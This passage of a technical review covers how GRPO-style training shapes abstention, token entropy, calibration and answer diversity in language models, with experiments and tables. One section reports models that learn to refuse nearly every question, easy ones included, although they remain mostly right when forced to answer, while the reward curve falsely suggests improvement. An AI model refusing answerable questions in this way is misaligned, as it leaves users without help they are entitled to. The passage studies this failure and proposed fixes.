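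Wei and colleagues also tried DPO on the CRAG questions with retrieved documents. The error rate was 43.7%, compared with 19.4% for GRPO with the three-valued reward. Repeating DPO on fresh responses lowered the error rate to 29.5% by the third round, but a fourth round raised it to 33.9%.

None of this shows whether the division distorted the threshold because, as Che and colleagues point out, a penalty of 1 already puts the threshold at 0.5, where the division would move it. In a more informative supplementary experiment, Wei and colleagues kept +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one but changed the reward for abstaining. Once the group mean is subtracted, only the differences between rewards matter. If abstaining scores 0.5, a right answer gains 0.5 over abstaining and a wrong one loses 1.5, which is the same ratio of loss to gain as c = 3. If abstaining scores −0.5, the ratio is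 the same as c = 1/3.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent penalty | Intended threshold | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 15.8% | 33.7% |

If every group had contained just one answer, the division would have made these three rewards identical. The abstention rates moved in the intended direction, so at least part of the penalty affected the model. Measuring how much of the penalty the division removed would require a second set of runs without it.

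Pan and colleagues also kept the division by the standard deviation, with groups of eight, and tried to adapt the abstention reward to each question. They set it to 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right, so abstaining earns a higher reward on harder questions. But because all the advantages in a group are computed from the same mean and standard deviation, raising the abstention reward can also lower the advantage of a right answer. In a group with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 lowers the right answer's advantage from 1.89 to 1.26, although that answer's own reward has not changed. Without the division, the advantage falls from 1.25 to 1.00, so the shared mean accounts for part of the loss and the division adds to it.

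In the TIAR experiments, the adaptive reward lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3% and barely changed the quality of abstentions. TIAR therefore computes advantages from the ordinary three-valued reward, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantages of abstentions. The model trained with TIAR abstained more appropriately than the one trained with the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same accuracy. This margin of 17 to 14 is weak evidence, because each result comes from a single training run and a smaller adjustment of 0.3 × (1 − 2p̂) made both accuracy and abstention quality collapse.

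### When a model stops answering altogether

Kalai and colleagues also recommend penalizing errors in evaluations. Che and colleagues agree that this is right for an agent that calculates its best choice, but show that a model trained by gradient steps can end up refusing nearly everything. The cause is the factor a × (1 − a) in the expected push. If hard questions dominate the training set, they drive down a, the probability of answering, and because all questions share the model's parameters, it falls on easy questions too. As a approaches zero, so does the effect of the reward. The penalty for drifting from the original model ought to pull the model back, but it contains the same vanishing factor.

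The team demonstrated this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering everything earned a negative reward on average. They used RLOO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to respond. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. During a collapse, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve looks as if the model is improving.

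A result from Wei and colleagues fits this account. When they replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. A strict checker rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, which could easily have made answering earn less reward on average than abstaining. Their models did not collapse this way with the language model judge. Che and colleagues suggest that answering probably earned more reward on average than abstaining in that training data.

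In the Qwen experiments, the model chose between answering and refusing with its first token, and free-text refusals remain untested. As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question and state a numerical confidence, training that number with a Brier reward alongside a reward for correctness, and applying the threshold only when the model is in use.

### Cautious phrases

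A model can also express doubt while giving an answer. A three-valued reward gives no more credit for that doubt than a right-or-wrong reward does, unless the judge misclassifies the cautious answer as an abstention.

Cautious words can still become more or less common, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose two of eight solutions to a problem are right, and the remark "Wait, is that correct?" appears in both of these and in two of the wrong ones. The advantages of the four solutions containing the remark sum to +1.0 under mean-centred GRPO and +2.3 under standard GRPO, so training makes the remark more likely. If it appears in one right solution and three wrong ones, the sum is zero under both. With right-or-wrong rewards, a phrase becomes more likely when it is more common among right responses than wrong ones, and dividing by the standard deviation cannot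 reverse this within a group.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. If self-checking mainly helps on hard problems, standard GRPO should encourage it more than mean-centred GRPO does. The refusal experiments don't isolate this effect because they count refusals and errors, not cautious phrases. A test would compare two runs that differ only in this division, counting cautious phrases before and after each.

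*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) calls such phrases epistemic verbalization and collects examples from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, such as "Wait, is that correct?" The paper argues that a model's internal signal that its reasoning is going wrong can influence later reasoning only once the model writes it down. If so, suppressing these remarks would reduce accuracy, and rewarding correctness should encourage the model to keep them.

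A model can, however, question itself at length while reasoning and then state its answer without any sign of doubt. It can also fail to question itself when it should. Shi and colleagues give an example in which they deleted key information from a problem about a list of consecutive numbers. After ordinary training, the model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. After training that included unanswerable problems, it reasoned that neither the starting number nor the length was known and wrote "I don't know".

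To reward cautious words directly, a trainer would have to decide what probability each word stands for. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. If the event happens, the Brier score of "possible" is 0.69 when the word is taken to mean 17% and 0.01 when it is taken to mean 89%, so the reward would depend mostly on which probability the trainer chose.

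## What group-relative advantages do to token entropy

Token entropy often drops close to zero early in GRPO training, and papers commonly describe the resulting model as overconfident. A short calculation explains most of the drop, whether or not advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### Why entropy falls when likely tokens do well

A language model computes a score called a logit, z, for each possible next token a, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

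π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)).

If a training step changes the logits by small amounts Δz(a), each probability changes by about π(a) × (Δz(a) − D), where D is the probability-weighted average of the changes. Putting this into the entropy H = −Σ π(a) log π(a) gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) × (Δz(a) − D) × log π(a) = −Cov(log π, Δz).

The covariance weights each token by its probability. When the logits of likely tokens rise relative to the others, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a paper on training agents, proves the same identity in continuous time and adds that a negative covariance makes entropy rise.

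The advantages enter through Δz. Averaged over the tokens the model might sample, a plain gradient step with learning rate η changes a logit by

Δz(a) = η × π(a) × (A(a) − Ā),

where A(a) is the average advantage of responses that continue with token a, and Ā is the average advantage over all tokens. GRPO's advantages sum to zero in each group, so Ā is close to zero and

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log π, π × A).

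*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents this formula as the cause of entropy collapse. *CGL* (2026) calls it a Matthew effect, because a token that is already likely gets the largest boost when its advantage is positive.

Suppose a model has three possible next tokens, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and only one of them leads to the right answer. The entropy is 0.80. With very large groups and a learning rate of 1, the formula gives these changes:

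| Token that leads to the right answer | Mean-centred advantages of the three tokens | Entropy change, mean-centred GRPO | Entropy change, standard GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 70% token | +0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | −0.099 | −0.215 |
| The 20% token | −0.2, +0.8, −0.2 | +0.066 | +0.166 |
| The 10% token | −0.1, −0.1, +0.9 | +0.032 | +0.107 |

Entropy falls only when the model's most probable token is correct. If the model's probabilities are accurate, this happens in 70% of such situations, and mean-centred GRPO changes entropy by −0.052 on average. A model can therefore lose entropy because its probabilities were already accurate. If each of the three tokens were correct a third of the time, the three changes in entropy would cancel.

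### Trading entropy for accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They sampled eight answers per problem, discarded groups whose answers all got the same score, and left out the penalty for drifting from the original model. In every run, token entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

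The decline seen with GRPO also occurred with REINFORCE++, another algorithm without a value function, and with PRIME, which trains a second model to reward intermediate steps.

For each model, the relation between accuracy R on the test problems and entropy H fitted a simple curve:

R = −a × exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. As entropy approaches zero, accuracy approaches b − a, so the curve implies a ceiling. Using only the first 36 training steps, Cui and colleagues predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a relation of the same form, but under strong assumptions, including a fully trained model that always earns the maximum reward.

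On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO, RLOO and PRIME followed the same curve of accuracy against entropy. RLOO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, yet its accuracy at any given entropy matched standard GRPO's. The curve doesn't show how quickly each algorithm moved along it, so an algorithm whose entropy collapses in 100 steps can share a curve with one that takes 1,000.

The relation also holds only if nothing in training maintains entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used an adjustable bonus to keep the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B near its starting value of 0.37. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems still rose, and ended higher than in the run where entropy collapsed. Accuracy can therefore improve without a loss of entropy, although in ordinary GRPO training entropy falls as accuracy rises.

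### How well the covariance predicts real training

To test their formula, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, taking plain gradient steps without clipping and treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, and its curve closely resembled the entropy loss curve. The covariance was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones, which is expected if the model's most probable answers are correct more often on easy prompts.

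Jin and colleagues got a less favourable result when they measured the covariance over individual tokens in five training set-ups. Its rank correlations with the fall in entropy were generally small. They suspect this is because the formula assumes plain gradient steps, whereas language models are usually trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using past gradients. Another possible reason is that the formula treats the logits at each point in a text as free to move independently, when they all depend on the same parameters.

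*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) helps locate the problem. It compared successive training checkpoints and calculated the covariance from the actual changes in the logits instead of from the advantages. This covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a rank correlation of 0.986 and a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

−Cov(log π, Δz) approximates the change in entropy accurately, as expected of a first-order expansion. The assumption that each logit moves in proportion to its token's probability and advantage is less reliable. The covariance between log-probability and advantage still explains why entropy tends to fall, but it doesn't predict well how much entropy will fall at a particular step.

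*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approximation to each sampled token. A token with a positive advantage lowers entropy if its probability is above exp(−H) and raises entropy if it is below. A negative advantage reverses these effects. In the three-token example, exp(−0.80) is 0.45, so boosting the 70% token lowers entropy and boosting either of the others raises it.

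Summing these estimates over each batch, they found that entropy-lowering tokens greatly outweighed entropy-raising ones in the first 50 steps of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when entropy fell from about 0.25 almost to zero. Their remedy, On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), multiplies the updates of entropy-raising tokens by 1 + λ and those of entropy-lowering tokens by 1 − λ, where

λ = (total lowering − total raising) / (total lowering + total raising).

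If the entropy-lowering tokens total 3 and the entropy-raising tokens total 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. Xu and colleagues report that this method gave the steadiest entropy and the best accuracy among those they compared, on two models and six mathematics benchmarks. The method does not change the group-relative advantages, including the division used to compute them.

### Training on only the positive or only the negative advantages

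Jin and colleagues argue that positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. Likely tokens are sampled most often, so a positive advantage usually makes an already likely token more likely. A negative advantage usually takes probability from a likely token and spreads it over the alternatives. They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by ignoring either the negative or the positive advantages. Each model answered every question 64 times.

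| Training | Final token entropy | Average accuracy, five mathematics benchmarks | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 (on training prompts) | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| Standard GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The model trained only on negative advantages had about 60 times the entropy of the model trained only on positive advantages, but the two ended with almost the same accuracy. The negative-only model solved more problems in at least one attempt, so some of its extra entropy was useful variety.

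The experiment supports the claim about positive advantages, but the argument behind it is incomplete. Likely tokens are sampled more often, but a rare token gets a larger boost when it is sampled, and for a constant advantage these effects cancel exactly on average. With right-or-wrong rewards, strengthening right responses and weakening wrong ones both push the model in the same average direction, towards answering correctly. When the 70% token is right in the three-token example, the positive advantage accounts for 30% of the fall in entropy and the negative advantages account for the rest. The average effect of a single small step therefore cannot explain why the two runs went in opposite directions.

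Clipping may explain the entropy results, since these runs made four updates per batch and clipping can take effect after the first. When all advantages are positive, clipping limits how far the probabilities of rare tokens can rise, while likely tokens keep gaining probability. It also limits how far rare tokens can fall when all advantages are negative, while likely tokens keep losing probability. Repeating both runs with one update per batch, where clipping has no effect, would test this explanation.

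Negative advantages can also make a model more certain. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on negative advantages alone, the average token probability rose in both its correct and incorrect responses.

### Moving the baseline

A response gets a positive advantage when its reward exceeds the baseline. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantile Advantage Estimation* that using the group mean as the baseline can make entropy either collapse or explode. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, the other seven responses have negative advantages, and training moves probability away from them, which can spread it across many other responses. If the model succeeds seven times out of eight, most responses have positive advantages, and training strengthens what the model already does.

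Their method replaces the group mean with a quantile of the group's rewards. Since the rewards are 1 or 0, the baseline is also 1 or 0. With the default setting, K = 0.4, it is 0 when at most 60% of the responses are right and 1 when more are. The method keeps the division. For groups of eight, the advantages are:

| Right answers in the group | Standard GRPO, right / wrong | Quantile baseline, right / wrong |
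|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +2.31 / 0 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 0 / −2.31 |

The model now learns only from the rare successes on hard problems and only from the remaining failures on easy ones. About 80% of responses had an advantage of zero.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. With the group mean as the baseline, entropy surged between steps 10 and 80, mostly because of responses with negative advantages, and accuracy later stopped improving. Replacing the group mean with a quantile kept entropy steadier and raised accuracy from 39.7% to 48.2% on AIME 2024 and from 32.7% to 34.9% on AIME 2025. The share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was nearly the same with both baselines, at 71.2% and 71.6%.

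They also offer a proof that a higher baseline always leads to higher entropy after one step. The proof uses the shortened formula Δz = η × π × A, which is valid only if the advantages average to zero, and a quantile baseline breaks that condition. In the full formula, a fixed baseline appears in both A(a) and Ā and cancels, which is the well-known result that subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't change the average update.

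The real improvement in training must come from things the average leaves out, such as noise in small groups, repeated updates and clipping. An ablation by Wu and colleagues suggests that clipping is a source. With the upper clipping limit at 28%, ignoring negative advantages on hard problems gave nearly the full benefit of the method, but at 20%, ignoring positive advantages on easy problems mattered more.

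### Clipping, repeated updates and entropy bonuses

Clipping with a 20% limit lets a token with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2% before its updates stop, whereas a token at 90% can rise to 100%. The upper limit therefore mainly holds back rare tokens with positive advantages, whose updates raise entropy. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by adding up the clipped tokens' estimated effects on entropy. Tokens stopped by the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, and those stopped by the lower limit would mostly have lowered it.

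Jin and colleagues varied the limits and the number of updates per batch:

| Updates per batch | Clipping limits, lower / upper | Final token entropy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% / 20% | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| 2 | 20% / 20% | 0.023 | 44.8% |
| 4 | 20% / 20% | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| 4 | None | 0.067 | 45.0% |
| 4 | 20% / 28% | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| 4 | 28% / 20% | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| 4 | 12% / 20% | 0.047 | 42.2% |

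Raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% was enough to make entropy rise instead of collapse. *Learning on the Job* (2025) reports the same effect when training Qwen3-8B on programming problems, along with a large improvement in test accuracy. In Jin and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell by a point, so the extra entropy is not always useful.

Entropy can also collapse without clipping. It fell to 0.067 without clipping, and to 0.118 with one update per batch, when clipping has no effect. Xu and colleagues saw entropy drop almost to zero with either one or eight updates per batch. Their single update used a learning rate nearly three times as high, which may be why the number of updates made less difference than in Jin and colleagues' experiment. Repeated updates mostly amplify the existing trend in entropy. With the upper limit at 28%, where entropy was rising, they made it rise faster.

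Final entropy also depends on the training data. With one update per batch, it was 0.118 on the full set of about 17,000 problems, but 0.024 on 616 problems chosen to resemble one another. *GRPODropout* (2026) reports that omitting some responses from the updates made final entropy 446% and 256% higher than GRPO's in two comparisons.

An entropy bonus adds the entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training objective. Cui and colleagues found the coefficient hard to tune. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, 0.005 kept it stable, and 0.01 made it grow out of control. Even the stable setting did not improve accuracy over their other baselines. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the original model also stabilized entropy but reduced accuracy.

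Restraining the few tokens with the highest covariance worked better. The top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Penalizing changes to such tokens kept entropy more than ten times as high as under GRPO, measured once entropy under GRPO had levelled off. It also raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

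*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a term based on token entropy to the advantage. In Jin and colleagues' test, final entropy was 0.017, slightly below standard GRPO's 0.018. This may be because the added term is a fixed number during the update. It rewards the token the model chose at an uncertain point, which can make the model more certain of that choice next time, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus directly rewards the model for staying uncertain.

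### Does the division matter?

No published experiment appears to change only the division by the group's standard deviation and report token entropy. *GDPO* (2026) removed the division alone, but measured tool-calling accuracy and formatting. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* compared how varied the model's answers were with and without it. The shared curve for GRPO and RLOO is the closest available evidence, but it does not establish how quickly entropy collapses.

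In theory, dividing by the group's standard deviation could raise or lower entropy. It multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number, so to first order it cannot turn a fall in entropy on one prompt into a rise. But Bay and Yearick show that it gives more weight to prompts the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Cui and colleagues found a high covariance on easy prompts, so the extra weight on those should speed up the entropy collapse, while the extra weight on hard prompts, where a rare token is more likely to be right, should slow it down.

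In the three-token example, if each token is right a third of the time, entropy stays the same on average without the division and rises by 0.019 with it. If the model's probabilities are accurate, entropy falls by 0.052 without the division and by 0.107 with it. But the division multiplies the advantages by 2.4 on average, so if the learning rate were cut to match, entropy would fall slightly less with the division than without it.

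A comparison with PPO is also missing. Xu and colleagues name PPO among the algorithms that suffer from entropy collapse, but do not include it in their experimental comparison. Cui and colleagues did not run PPO with a learned value function either. The covariance formula does not depend on where the baseline comes from, so PPO should also lose entropy whenever the model's likely tokens earn higher rewards.

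### What token entropy reveals about hedging

Jin and colleagues measured entropy and calibration in the same models. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses a higher average log probability per token than its incorrect ones. After GRPO, both averages were higher and closer together. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed in the same way.

They then varied the entropy bonus. A coefficient of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, made the model more confident and narrowed the gap further, while coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 had the opposite effect. Because they set the coefficient themselves, this is better evidence than a correlation between two trends. But confidence measured from token probabilities is closely related to token entropy, so rewarding entropy was almost certain to lower confidence. The change in the gap is more informative because the bonus does not depend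 on whether a response is right.

Jin and colleagues say their result agrees with that of Bereket and Leskovec, but the two experiments measured different things. Bereket and Leskovec studied the probabilities that models reported, and traced their overconfidence to dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. Jin and colleagues measured token probabilities and used this division throughout. Wang and colleagues saw a similar decline without the division.

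After training, token entropy still carries some information about whether an answer is right. Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong responses to the same questions in 12 models trained with six GRPO-style methods. The wrong responses had higher token entropy in all 12 models, and the difference was statistically clear in 10. A developer could use token entropy to flag doubtful answers, but someone who reads only the text can't see it.

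Token entropy is a better indicator of how much a model's sampled responses vary. Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between entropy and the variety of word sequences in a model's responses. However, much of this variety may be in the wording. Yu and colleagues sorted correct solutions by method and found that models trained with GRPO kept 94% of the original variety of methods at 3 billion parameters and 90% at 7 billion.

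Cautious words can become rarer even while entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, is high. Wu and colleagues recorded which words appeared at high-entropy points during DAPO training. "Wait" and "perhaps" were common at step 20, but by step 80, after entropy had surged, "so" and "let" had largely replaced them.

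## Rewards for varied answers, and how subtracting the group mean weakens them

A model can also express uncertainty by varying its answers. Suppose 60% of the adults in a country favour a new tax and 40% oppose it, and a researcher asks a language model a thousand times to answer as a randomly chosen adult from that country. No single answer is correct, but about 600 of the thousand should be in favour. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) calls this match between a model's answers and a population's opinions distributional alignment. It cites evidence that the percentages a model states are closer to human opinion than the probabilities it assigns to its answers, which are often concentrated on one or two options.

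A reward that scores each answer by itself makes the concentration worse. If the reward for an answer equals the share of people who gave it, always answering "in favour" earns 0.60, while answering in the human proportions earns an average of only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) used GRPO with this kind of reward to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the World Values Survey. Training raised the model's accuracy at predicting individual respondents' answers from 38.4% to 47.5%, but reduced the standard deviation of its answers from 73% of the human level to 21%. The model gave its most likely answer for each respondent's description, so the standard deviation measures variation between simulated respondents, not between repeated samples. Any algorithm that maximized this reward would have the same effect.

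### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

To reward the right proportions, a trainer has to compare responses with one another. One suitable reward for a response y is

r = 2 × t(y) − (share of the other responses in the group that give the same answer),

where t(y) is the share of people who give that answer. If the model gives each answer with probability π, the expected reward is Σt² − Σ(π − t)², which is highest when π equals t for every answer.

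Mean-centred GRPO does not maximize this reward. With ordinary rewards, the other responses' rewards do not depend on the response being scored, so subtracting the group mean only scales the average update by a constant, as *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) also proves. With this reward, each "in favour" lowers the reward of every other "in favour" in the group, so subtracting the mean does more than rescale the update.

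In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues derive the consequence for any reward that treats the other responses in the group alike. Let own(y) be the reward that a response y can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total reward that the other G − 1 responses can expect when y is in their group. The group's expected reward rises fastest in the direction given by the average of

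[own(y) + ext(y)] × ∇ log π(y).

RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses, which is ext(y)/(G − 1) on average when y is in the group. Its update is therefore the average of

[own(y) − ext(y)/(G − 1)] × ∇ log π(y),

and mean-centred GRPO moves in the same direction. A response's effect on the rest of the group should count with a weight of +1, but it counts with a weight of −1/(G − 1). Training therefore favours responses that lower the others' rewards, which is why the paper compares it to a zero-sum tournament. With ordinary rewards ext(y) is the same for every response, so it drops out.

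A trainer might prefer to judge each response on its own reward, with the other responses held fixed. A baseline taken from other prompts would do this, because it gives a weight of zero. Mean-centred GRPO doesn't do this either, because its weight is negative at every group size.

### Groups of two

The weight is −1 when there are only two responses. For the tax question, the possible groups are:

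| Answers | Rewards | Total | Mean-centred advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, for | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0, 0 |
| For, against | 1.2, 0.8 | 2.0 | +0.2, −0.2 |
| Against, against | −0.2, −0.2 | −0.4 | 0, 0 |

The mixed pair has by far the highest total reward, but it only makes "for" more likely and "against" less likely. When the two answers match, both responses receive the same penalty, so subtracting the group mean cancels it. Training therefore pushes the model towards "for", whatever its current proportions of the two answers, until it never answers "against".

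Crediting each response with its group's total would work. If the model already answers "for" 60% of the time, a "for" response belongs to a group with an average total of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 1.04. For an "against" response, the average is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × (−0.4) = 1.04. Neither answer has an advantage, so the proportions stay the same.

Open-ended prompts have the same problem. Suppose each group has two responses, and the reward is q × (1 + 2d), where q is a response's quality and d is its distance in meaning from the other response. Two completely different answers of quality 0.8 get a reward of 2.4 each, and two copies of one of them get 0.8 each, but subtracting the group mean makes every advantage zero in both cases. If the qualities are 0.8 and 0.6, the weaker answer's advantage is −0.1 when the two mean the same and −0.3 when they are completely different, so the diversity bonus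 discourages the weaker answer most when it adds variety.

### How much of the bonus survives in larger groups

Consider a bonus equal to a response's average distance from the others. The response earns this bonus itself and adds the same amount to the others' bonuses, so it should count twice. Mean-centred GRPO counts it 1 − 1/(G − 1) times. The share that survives is

(G − 2) / (2(G − 1)),

which is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight. It approaches one half in very large groups but never reaches it.

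For the matching reward, the loss makes common answers too common and eliminates rare ones. Take a question on which people divide 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% among four answers. According to the formulas Gao and colleagues derive, a model free to choose any proportions ends up here:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Mean-centred GRPO, groups of 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
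| Mean-centred GRPO, groups of 4 | 72.5% | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean-centred GRPO, groups of 8 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Baseline from other prompts | 63.3% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 0% |

As groups grow, mean-centred GRPO approaches the last row, not the human proportions.

A trainer can sometimes compensate by increasing the bonus. If both responses in a pair get the same bonus for differing, multiplying it by 3 in groups of four, or by 7/3 in groups of eight, restores the correct average update. No multiplier helps in groups of two, because subtracting the mean cancels the bonus entirely. If the bonus also depends on quality, no multiplier restores the update exactly, because the better response in a pair gets more of the bonus. In exact calculations with such a reward, the best multiplier recovered on average 11% of the attainable reward for groups of two, 89% for groups of four and 96% for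 groups of eight.

### Tests on a 9-billion-parameter model

Gao and colleagues propose a corrected estimator, Team-GRPO, with the advantage

G × (mean reward of the group − mean reward of the group without this response).

The second mean is recalculated as if the response had never been sampled, so it doesn't depend on that response. If the reward compares responses in pairs, recalculating the mean requires no further calls to a reward model. In a group of two, removing the response leaves only one to score, so the advantage is instead the total reward minus an estimate based on the other response and the rest of the batch.

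The first test trained Qwen3.5-9B on prompts with four lettered options, worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. The team read the model's probabilities directly and compared them with the predictions. With a bonus weight of 1, the model trained with mean-centred GRPO in groups of two always chose the best option, as predicted. In groups of four, it chose that option 87.8% of the time, close to the predicted 87.5%. The corrected estimator was predicted to spread the answers 54%, 29%, 14% and 4%, and the results were close to that for all three group sizes. Mean-centred GRPO in groups of four produced a similar spread after the team tripled the bonus. In each of the 12 runs, the differences between predicted and observed probabilities added up to no more than 0.018.

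The second test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in different countries. The model answered as a randomly selected adult from a given country, and the team trained it with the matching reward. The table shows the error on 510 questions not in the training data. The error is the sum of squared differences between the model's proportions and the human ones. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

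| Training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Standard GRPO | 0.508 | 0.207 | Not run |
| Corrected estimator | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

Although the reward was for matching human disagreement, mean-centred training in groups of two almost eliminated disagreement among the model's samples. After training, on 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the samples agreed, compared with about 17% of items before training. In larger groups, mean-centred GRPO did slightly better than no training, so the severe failure is specific to pairs. A baseline from other prompts gave an error of 0.131, between the errors of the other two methods, as the theory predicts.

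The third test used NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten answers to each open-ended prompt are meaningfully different. Its utility score also accounts for the answers' quality. The training reward multiplied quality by a diversity bonus. The results are averages over three runs.

| Training | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
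| Mean-centred GRPO, groups of 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Corrected estimator, groups of 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| Mean-centred GRPO, groups of 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Corrected estimator, groups of 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

The model trained with mean-centred GRPO in groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten samples when asked to pick a random prime number between 1 and 50. Increasing the diversity bonus made its answers less varied, as the calculation for pairs suggests. But the GRPO model's first answer was better on average than the corrected model's, so GRPO is the better choice for someone who asks only once. The corrected model still gave more distinct answers when the team compared checkpoints that had drifted equally far from the original model, and when a different language model judged the answers.

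Earlier results suggest that a strong enough diversity bonus can preserve variety even when the group mean is subtracted. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* multiplied quality by the share of the other responses that differed in meaning, so a response that repeated the others received no reward. It used groups of eight and subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 5.49 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.28 before training and 2.08 after GRPO on quality alone. The paper did not test a corrected baseline, so the bias may still have reduced variety.

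### What the division adds

Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't restore the bonus that subtracting the mean removed. In groups of two, the division leaves only the sign of the reward difference, and a bonus that both responses share doesn't affect that difference.

In larger groups, the division's effect has no consistent direction. On the four-option prompts, it lowered the predicted share of the best option from 87.5% to 68.6% in groups of four and from 79.2% to 71.3% in groups of eight, but left it almost unchanged in groups of six. The trained models came within a percentage point of the predictions for groups of four and eight, so the division made answers more varied in this experiment. On GlobalOpinionQA, the error was slightly higher with the division, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs, which reached 0.042.

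When the reward depends on the group of answers, subtracting the group mean is enough to distort training. The bias in reported probabilities, by contrast, comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, and subtracting the mean without dividing avoids it.

### Other ways to match a distribution

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, had already described the problem with the group mean for a reward that matches a distribution. They wanted models to draw samples from a distribution stated in the prompt. When they told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that a coin lands on heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%. Scoring the whole group and giving every response that score cannot fix this under GRPO, because equal rewards leave every advantage at zero. Their reward for each response is instead

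2 × (target share of its answer − share of the other responses with the same answer).

This doubles the matching reward's penalty for repetition, which gives the correct average update if nothing more is subtracted. Subtracting the group mean adds a push towards concentration, with a weight of 1/G. Arabi and colleagues prove that in groups of two, this push leads to the single most likely answer. In their groups of 64, it shifts the final probabilities by at most 1.6 percentage points in total. They left out the division because the size of their reward measures how far the model is from the target.

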